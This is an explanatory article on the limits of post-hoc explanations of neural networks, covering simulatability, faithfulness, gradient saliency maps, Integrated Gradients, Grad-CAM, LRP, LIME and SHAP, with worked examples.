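# The limits of post-hoc explanations of neural networks: gradients, saliency maps, feature lists, rules and programs

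## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would count as understanding a network?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after training without changing the model. Most of the work concerns neural networks, and most of it addresses the narrow question of why a network gave a particular output for a particular input. The explanation may be a saliency map, which marks the important pixels of a photograph, a list of input features with a number beside each, an if-then rule, or a short program. Interest in these methods grew quickly in the 2010s, as people began using machine learning in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people want reasons for decisions and wrong explanations can do harm.

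A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input features (such as pixel brightnesses or an applicant's income and debts), and returns a score for each possible class, such as "will repay" and "will default". The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. Anyone who has the file of weights therefore already has a complete and exact description of the function, which raises the question of why they would also need an explanation.

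### Why reading the weights is not enough

A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run small models by hand. One network on their worksheets had two inputs, *a* and *b*, and 25 weights and constants in all. Its first layer computes three numbers:

- f = max(0, −2.42*a* + 0.84)
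- g = max(0, −0.21*a* + 0.05*b* − 0.58)
- h = max(0, 1.32*a* + 0.06*b* + 0.31)

A second layer combines these in three more sums of the same kind, and the network outputs "yes" if a final sum is positive and "no" if it is negative.

Few people could tell from those numbers that the network follows a simple rule. For any *b* between −200 and 200, it outputs "yes" when *a* is above a cut-off slightly below zero and "no" when *a* is below it. The size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect. The largest weight, −2.42, multiplies *a* in the first line, but at *a* = −85 and *b* = −17 all three sums in the second layer are negative and become zero, so the output depends only on the last constant, −4.78. A weight's contribution depends on which units the input switches off, and that depends on the other weights.

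Even with worksheets that led them through each multiplication, people worked out the answers of such networks correctly only 556 times in 930, compared with 717 in 930 for decision trees. Guessing would give about half. A participant who did every calculation correctly would still not have learned about the cut-off. Working through each multiplication by hand is also impractical for image classifiers, which have millions of weights, and for language models, which have billions.

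### Simple models and explanations after the fact

One way around the problem is to use a model that a person can follow. Rudin (2018) gives a complete example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The model predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if they are male and aged 18 to 20, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if they have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Nobody needs a separate explanation of that model. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a model that nobody can follow, and it can differ from what the model actually does. Rudin prefers models that people can follow wherever the stakes are high. However, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that language models and many other modern systems have no known simple equivalent.

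"Simple enough to follow" needs some unpacking, and the usual starting point is Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Transparency then comes in several forms:

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction.
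- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to training. One can prove, for example, that the procedure will settle on a unique solution, as one can for linear models and cannot for deep networks.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers recognised decision trees, rules and linear models as the interpretable kinds. Lipton's argument implies that their interpretability depends on their size, since a linear model with thousands of features or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. Decomposability is fragile too. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and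 weak immunity, so a reader who treats the sign as the effect of vaccination may get that effect backwards.

Lipton argues that post-hoc explanations can carry useful information without exposing a model's mechanism. They are also the only kind of interpretability that humans offer, since people explain their decisions without revealing how their brains produced them. But Lipton warns that researchers who tune explanations to please readers may, deliberately or not, build a method that gives misleading but plausible answers. He compares this with university admissions, where attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination. Anyone who offers a post-hoc method should therefore set a clear objective and provide evidence that the method meets it.

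Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the patterns in a model's behaviour over all inputs. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that global explanations suit scientific understanding or a search for bias, and local explanations suit justifying a single decision.

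Global and local explanations can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct. In the little network above, a global explanation would be that the output depends almost entirely on *a*. A local explanation at *a* = −85 would be that neither input matters, because changing either by a few units does not change the output. Most post-hoc methods for neural networks are local, and it is seldom obvious how far from the original input their explanations hold. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

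### Prediction as a test of understanding

If stepping through the arithmetic is neither feasible nor especially enlightening, we need some other sign of understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people to predict the model's behavior. In their **forward simulation** test, a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output. The right answer is the model's actual output, even if the model is mistaken. In their **counterfactual simulation** test, the person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different, specified output.

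Counterfactual simulation now usually means showing people one input and the model's output, then asking them to predict the output after the input is edited. Hase and Bansal (2020) used this version in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, editing the inputs themselves because collecting and checking people's own edits is slow.

Hase and Bansal also found a flaw in the forward test, which is that many explanations reveal the model's answer. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one input, includes a predicted probability, so a person who sees the explanation of an input can read off the model's answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanations, since people can learn a good deal about a model just from watching it answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate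 Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) use the same before-and-after design for language models.

This gives "simulatability" a looser meaning than Lipton's, and one that is more useful for large networks. It is how well a person can predict, by any method, the model's outputs on inputs whose outputs they have not seen. Someone who knows that the small network outputs "yes" when *a* is above roughly zero can simulate it very well without doing any of its arithmetic.

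### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes **faithfulness**, how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, from **plausibility**, how convincing it looks to a person. Most later work uses this distinction. **Simulatability**, how well an explanation helps people predict the model's behavior, is a third property, and an explanation can have any one of the three without the others.

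A full list of weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can simulate a large network from it. Even a small model can be hard to simulate from its weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people a linear model of New York apartment prices. Those who saw all eight of its coefficients were worse at guessing its output than those who saw none.

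An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. To illustrate this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and doubt the odd ones, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted text has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Good decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. A person's opinion of the heatmap is not evidence either, because anyone able to judge whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model.

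Real heatmaps can also be convincing for poor reasons. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, but a reader who saw only the first would probably find it persuasive.

A false explanation can also predict a model well. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, in a population where both are correlated with race. A surrogate model (a simple model fitted to imitate another) might use race instead and still reproduce most of the predictions. People who learned the surrogate's rule could do well at forward simulation while believing something untrue about the model. Counterfactual simulation would reveal this mistake, because changing only a person's race would not change the model's output. This is a good reason to run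 both tests. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing the input and checking how the network's score changes, because they can't judge it from the explanation alone. Two common tests apply to explanations that pick out certain words. An explanation passes the sufficiency test if the score stays high when only those words remain, and the comprehensiveness test if the score falls when they are deleted. Suppose a network calls a review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", the review contains both, and the explanation names only "awful". The score stays high when only "awful" remains, so the explanation passes the sufficiency test. The score also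 stays high when "awful" is deleted, because "dreadful" is still there, so the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests, including these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, neither test is mistaken. Highlighting a word might mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word would have been enough to produce the prediction, and the general idea of faithfulness does not determine which meaning applies. A claim that a method is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test.

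Researchers also disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong on some inputs. Rudin considers this nearly disqualifying, because if an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a user cannot tell which tenth of the explanations to disbelieve. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations will be imperfect, and conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than ask whether it is faithful. Their position is more practical, but it answers Rudin only if someone can tell in advance which inputs the explanation will get wrong.

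### What people want explanations for

How much these failures matter depends on what the explanation is for. Some people want to predict the model's behavior, for example once it is in use. A developer may want to find faults, such as reliance on a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A doctor has to decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis, and someone refused a loan may want to challenge the decision.

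An explanation can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another. Jacovi and Goldberg's rigged heatmap would help the doctor, at least until the pattern broke, but would lead the developer to look for faults that do not exist. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations with different strengths on simulated users. Faithful explanations worked best for spotting whether a model used a forbidden feature. Robust explanations, which change little between similar inputs, worked best for counterfactual simulation, and short ones worked best for forward simulation under time pressure. Real people may differ from simulated ones, but the result suggests that no single explanation is best for all tasks.

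The law on challenging decisions shows how specific an explanation's purpose can be. A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is a requirement of faithfulness. The guidance does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an accurate notice can still leave the applicant unsure what to change. European law requires more. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in a decision and how far different data would have changed the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, which rules out simply providing the full list of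 weights. The court's standard is roughly that an explanation should enable someone to pass a counterfactual simulation test.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project each had worked on. Twenty wanted the explanations to increase trust, and 18 wanted to debug a model. Eight had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked.

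## What does an input gradient or saliency map compute?

Many local explanations of neural networks start by measuring how fast the output changes when one input feature changes by a tiny amount. For a network *f* and an input *x*, the **input gradient** lists this rate, ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, for each feature *i*. An entry of 3 means that raising that feature by 0.001, with the others fixed, raises the output by about 0.003. The gradient takes little computation because backpropagation, which training already uses to find how each weight affects the output, can compute every entry in one backward pass through the layers.

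Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of a class's probability with respect to the input. The sign of each entry gives the direction of that feature's effect, and its size gives the strength. One of their classifiers separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. It had no usable gradient, so they differentiated a smooth surrogate model. The gradients showed that flowers of one species were not classified as *versicolor* because their petals were too small, and flowers of the other because their petals were too large. A single weight on petal size for all flowers could not express both reasons.

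In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the gradient of a class's score with respect to every colour value in a photograph, dropped the signs, kept the largest of the three resulting values at each pixel and drew it as brightness. They justified this by comparison with linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A network is not linear, but very close to one image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights.

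These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without object positions. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had fuller supervision.

### When the output stops responding

The main weakness of the gradient shows up in a function of two features:

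*f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*)

Suppose that *x₁* and *x₂* are the strengths of two warning signs and *f* is an alarm level equal to their sum, capped at 1. At the point (1, 1), both signs are at full strength and their sum is 2, so the alarm level is 1. A small change to either sign leaves the sum above 1 and the alarm level unchanged, so the gradient is (0, 0). This is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network that computes this function.

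The gradient of (0, 0) correctly shows that a slight change in either sign would not alter the alarm. It does not show what set the alarm off, since the level would be 0 without the two signs. It also reveals very little about the function at other inputs. A broken alarm stuck at 1 has the same output and gradient at (1, 1), so someone who saw only those could not tell the two alarms apart.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value, giving *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. It is meant to measure a feature's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to the feature. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a network, it estimates how far the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016, *Not Just A Black Box*). At (1, 1) the slope is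 zero, so the product is zero.

Assuming a constant slope can also make contributions far too large. A unit that computes max(0, *x* − 10) outputs only 0.1 at *x* = 10.1, but gradient times input assigns *x* a contribution of 10.1. At *x* = 9.9, the contribution is zero.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting slopes on the way to the input instead of only at the input. Their method, **Integrated Gradients**, needs a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's slope along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moved:

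IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In the alarm example with a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (*α*, *α*), where the output is min(1, 2*α*). The slope with respect to each feature is 1 until *α* reaches one half and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

These two numbers add up to 1, the rise in output between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It always holds for the exact integral, so users can check their approximation against it, which typically averages slopes at 20 to 300 points. But completeness is a weak constraint by itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely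 many lists of attributions satisfy it.

The 0.5s correctly divide the rise from 0 to 1 between two features that play identical roles, but they don't give the effect of removing one feature. If *x₁* drops to 0 while *x₂* stays at 1, the alarm level is still 1. Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5 to each feature in an alarm that computes (*x₁* + *x₂*)/2, where removing one feature halves the level. So the explanation is the same whether either feature is enough for a full alarm or both are necessary.

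The attributions also depend on the baseline. From a baseline of (0.5, 0), the two features in the original example get 1/6 and 1/3. From (1, 0), where the alarm is already at its maximum, both get zero. All of these calculations are correct, but they divide up different changes in output, so an attribution reported without its baseline is incomplete.

For images, the factor (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) means that a pixel matching the baseline receives zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed the same problem with multiplying by the input. If zero encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The multiplication can also copy an edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has no edge.

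Some saliency maps can change with the number that encodes black, even when the classifier's outputs don't. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers that computed the same outputs, one from pixel values between 0 and 1 and the other from values between −1 and 0. Their plain gradients were identical. Gradient times input gave different maps, and so did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, because zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. The Integrated Gradients maps agreed when the baseline was a black image for both classifiers.

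Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A black image qualifies, but they say an image of random noise does too. Shrikumar and colleagues, whose DeepLIFT method also measures differences from a reference, used all-black images for handwritten digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or several shuffled copies of the sequence. These choices are sensible but come from knowledge of the subject, not from the network.

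Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that meets a set of reasonable requirements, such as giving equal credit to features with identical roles, but the proof does not determine which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that such uniqueness results assume a class of methods and a path chosen in advance.

The method has still been useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted whether molecules were active against a biological target, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to discover a flaw in the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

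### Methods that change the backward pass

Other methods replace part of the gradient calculation with their own rules. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced **Guided Backpropagation** in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to see which parts of an image activated units deep inside a network. An existing technique failed to give recognisable pictures for the higher layers of their network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any unit that is switched off. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative, which removes the units that would lower the activation under study. The pictures are much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient.

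The alarm function shows how Guided Backpropagation can miss features that matter and highlight features to which the output does not respond. One network that computes this function is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x₁* − *x₂*). At (0.2, 0.2) the true gradient is (1, 1), but the signal passed back to the only hidden unit is negative, so Guided Backpropagation gives (0, 0). Another network, max(0, *x₁* + *x₂*) − max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* − 1), gives the same outputs for all non-negative inputs. At (1, 1) the contributions of its two hidden units cancel and the true gradient is (0, 0), but Guided Backpropagation discards the negative contribution and gives (1, 1). The results of Guided Backpropagation therefore depend on how the network is built, whereas plain gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function that the network computes.

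**Grad-CAM** addressed a different complaint. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation pictures for "cat" and "dog" were almost the same. Their method works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids *Aᵏ*, each recording where in the image some learned pattern appears. It averages the gradient of the class score *y* over the *Z* cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid, then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

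*αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏ* (summing over the cells of grid *k*)

map = max(0, Σ*ₖ* *αₖAᵏ*)

The resulting maps do separate the cat from the dog. When Selvaraju and colleagues used maps from VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, to locate objects, Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for plain gradient maps. But the grid was only 14 by 14 cells, so a map could show that the cat's region mattered but not whether the stripes or the ears did. Selvaraju and colleagues added detail by multiplying the map by a Guided Backpropagation picture, so the fine detail in the combined image comes from a method that barely distinguishes between the classes.

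Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that the slope at a point has no direct relationship to the value of the output there, and the value was what they wanted to explain. **Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, a unit *k* with relevance *Rₖ* passes a share to each unit *i* that feeds it, in proportion to what *i* contributed:

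*Rᵢ←ₖ* = *Rₖ* × *aᵢwᵢₖ* / Σ*ₕ* *aₕwₕₖ*

Here *aᵢ* is the output of unit *i* and *wᵢₖ* is the weight on its connection to *k*. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and small differences between these rules can change the result. In the two-unit version of the alarm at (1, 1), the basic rule gives each feature 0.5 if it divides the relevance only among the features, and 0 if it also assigns a share to the constant inside the second unit. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the version with constants equals gradient times input for networks built from straight-line pieces, so it saturates in the same way.

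Newer architectures need more rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes rules for the multiplications and normalisation steps in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Early implementations for transformers left out whole blocks of the network.

### Class scores do not have fixed gradients

Most of these methods can explain either a class's score or its probability, and the choice matters more than it seems to. A classifier converts its scores *s₁*, *s₂*, … into probabilities with the softmax function, *pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered what happens if someone adds the same function *g*(*x*) to every score:

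exp(*sᵢ* + *g*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ* + *g*) = exp(*g*) exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*g*) Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*)) = *pᵢ*

∇(*sᵢ* + *g*) = ∇*sᵢ* + ∇*g*

Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every score before the softmax leaves every probability unchanged but shifts the gradient of every score by ∇*g*. Since *g* can be any differentiable function, two networks that make identical predictions can have completely different saliency maps when the maps are computed from the scores.

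*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a larger version of VGG-16. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the scores tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

The argument doesn't apply to gradients of the probabilities, because adding *g* to every score leaves each *pᵢ* unchanged, or to the difference between two classes' score gradients, because ∇*g* cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues had suggested a related repair in 2016, subtracting the average over the classes from the final layer's weights.

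Explaining a network's probabilities instead of its scores has a drawback, because probabilities saturate. When a network is 99.99 per cent sure, almost no small change to the input moves the probability, so its gradient is close to zero. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods and Integrated Gradients located the relevant region better with scores, whereas methods in the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities. Using the difference between two classes' scores avoids both saturation and the problem with using a single class's score, but it answers the narrower question of why the network favoured one class over the other.

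### Noisy maps and clear ones

Raw gradient maps of ordinary image networks look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), most of the high-gradient pixels in a photograph of a camera lay outside the camera, even after parts of the background were blacked out. A large gradient on a blacked-out pixel means that the score would change if the pixel changed; it cannot mean that something visible there supported the prediction.

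Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes themselves fluctuate. The networks they studied are built from units that switch on and off, and each switch changes the slope abruptly. They moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. It swung widely, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their remedy, **SmoothGrad**, makes *n* copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the maps:

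SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x* + noise)

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies improved them little. SmoothGrad describes a wider neighbourhood than the gradient does, and its width depends on the noise. In the alarm example at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 8 per cent of the copies on the slope, so each feature gets about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.15, each gets almost nothing. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that some of the noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, and that these add more noise to the map.

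Smilkov and colleagues cautioned that the speckles they had smoothed away might faithfully describe a network that depends on scattered pixels. Research on adversarial examples, images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. If an attacker can change every colour value by up to *ε*, the score can move by roughly *ε* times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. A 224 by 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, so with a slope of only 0.01 at each, changes of 0.01 could move the score by about 15. Slopes that look like meaningless speckle can therefore add up to a serious weakness that a smoothed map hides.

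This also suggests why adversarially robust networks have clearer maps. Their training includes such altered images, which penalises many small slopes in places that do not help separate the classes. The remaining slopes tend to follow the object. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) cites work linking stable predictions and stable attributions through a limit on how steeply the output can change. Srinivas and Fleuret, however, considered the cause of the clearer maps unresolved.

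They proposed a general explanation for the structure in gradient maps. If we read a class score as an estimate of how typical an image is of that class, its gradient shows how to make the image more typical, which is not necessarily what the network uses to tell the class from others. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that pushed the scores to be good estimates of typicality. The gradients became more structured and did better on their tests of explanatory power, but accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Weakening the estimates had the opposite effect on the gradients.

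A clear map from a robust network may well describe that network accurately, but it is not evidence about an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. Clarity is not evidence of faithfulness within a single network either, which is one reason researchers also check whether a map changes when they randomise the weights. The softmax argument shows this without an experiment, because someone could choose *g* to make a classifier's map for "dog" either a crisp outline of a dog or noise, without changing any predictions.

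## How does changing the input produce a list of important features?

Gradients describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and calculating them requires the network's weights. Another method is to make larger changes to the input, such as covering part of a photograph or deleting a word, and record how the output changes. This only requires running the model, so it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradients, and on networks whose owners keep the weights secret.

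The simplest version is **occlusion**, which removes one feature at a time and measures its importance by how much the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output at each position, to test whether the classifier recognised the object or only its surroundings. The size of the square affects the resulting map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and considered 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

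Occlusion can give misleading scores when either of two features would be enough to produce the output. Take the alarm function from the previous section, *f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*), at the point (1, 1), and let "absent" mean 0. Removing *x₁* leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the output does not change and *x₁* gets an importance of 0, as does *x₂*. Both numbers are correct, but they don't show that the output would drop to 0 if both signs disappeared. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, warn that the same thing can happen to a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together. Removing features in combinations can reveal their joint effect, but someone then has to decide how to turn the results into one number per feature.

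### LIME fits a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a linear surrogate model to the results. Their method, **LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows:

1. Choose features that a person can read. For a text these are its words, and for a photograph they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The model itself may use quite different features.
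2. Make altered copies of the input, switching off a random selection of these features in each one by deleting the words or greying out the patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* is the width of the neighbourhood. Copies that differ more from the original count for less.
5. Pick at most *K* features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model to the outputs using only those features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

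Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top prediction for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME, the patches supporting that prediction included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. In their best-known demonstration, LIME highlighted the snow behind a husky that a classifier had mistaken for a wolf.

LIME's developers also tested it on models whose important features they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using no more than ten words in any review, and LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words. A method that removed words one by one did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. The test favoured LIME by letting it list ten words, the most the models could use in any review. It also checked only whether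 the right words appeared, not whether their coefficients were accurate.

The alarm function shows what the coefficients can get wrong. There are four on/off combinations of the two signs, and the output is 0 when both are off and 1 otherwise. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

0.25 + 0.5*z₁* + 0.5*z₂*

where *zᵢ* is 1 if sign *i* is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike occlusion, this gives both signs some credit. But it predicts 1.25 for the original input, where the true output is 1, and 0.25 when both signs are off, where the true output is 0. No linear model can match all four outputs, because the effect of each sign depends on whether the other is on.

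Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggested telling users how well the explanation fits the model. They also acknowledged that the chosen readable features can be unable to express the correct explanation. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro".

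### How wide is the neighbourhood?

The slopes of 0.5 came from counting all four combinations equally. If we instead use LIME's weights, with *D*² equal to the number of signs switched off, each slope is *q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* = exp(−1/*σ*²). Each slope is 0.44 at a width *σ* of 2, 0.27 at a width of 1 and 0.02 at a width of 0.5. As the width shrinks, copies with both signs missing stop mattering and the slopes approach 0, which is the answer occlusion gives. Both slopes are also 0 if we vary the strength of the signs slightly instead of switching them off, because the output is always 1 very near (1, 1) and the surrogate is flat there.

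None of these widths is wrong, but each describes a different neighbourhood, and a user who sees only "0.27" can't tell which one was used. LIME's version for tables of data has a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), so the neighbourhood grows as the table gains columns. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) treated the default as simply 0.75 and noted that it came without explanation. On a wine dataset, a width of 0.1 set every coefficient to zero, while a width of 100 changed the order of the features.

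Several mathematical analyses have found the same sensitivity. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) showed that some widths can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that is important to the prediction. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that changing the width can reverse a coefficient's sign, turning evidence for a class into evidence against it. However, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proved that features the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. An adequately sampled LIME explanation is therefore unlikely to give much weight to an unused feature, but a zero coefficient is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

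Showing only *K* features can also hide some that matter. With *K* = 1, the explanation of the alarm would include only one of the two signs, although they play identical roles. Ribeiro and colleagues used *K* = 6 or 10 in most of their experiments and left the choice of *K* to future work.

### SHAP divides the output among the features

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights were a matter of judgement. Their method, **SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations), instead bases its weights on a principle, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together.

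Suppose we start knowing none of the features and reveal them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when we reveal it. The credit depends on the order, so we average it over every possible order. In the alarm example, whichever of *x₁* and *x₂* comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average credit of 0.5.

To write this in general, let *F* be the set of *d* features and let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the features in *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

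*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* of the other features. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds once we know *S*. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Most models can't run with part of the input missing, so *v*, the value function, needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee used the model's expected output given the known features:

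*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S* ]

With no features known, this is the model's average output. With all of them known, it is the output for the input in question. Whatever the order, the steps from one to the other must add up to the difference between them, so the averages must as well:

*φ₁* + *φ₂* + … + *φ_d* = *f*(*x*) − E[ *f*(*X*) ]

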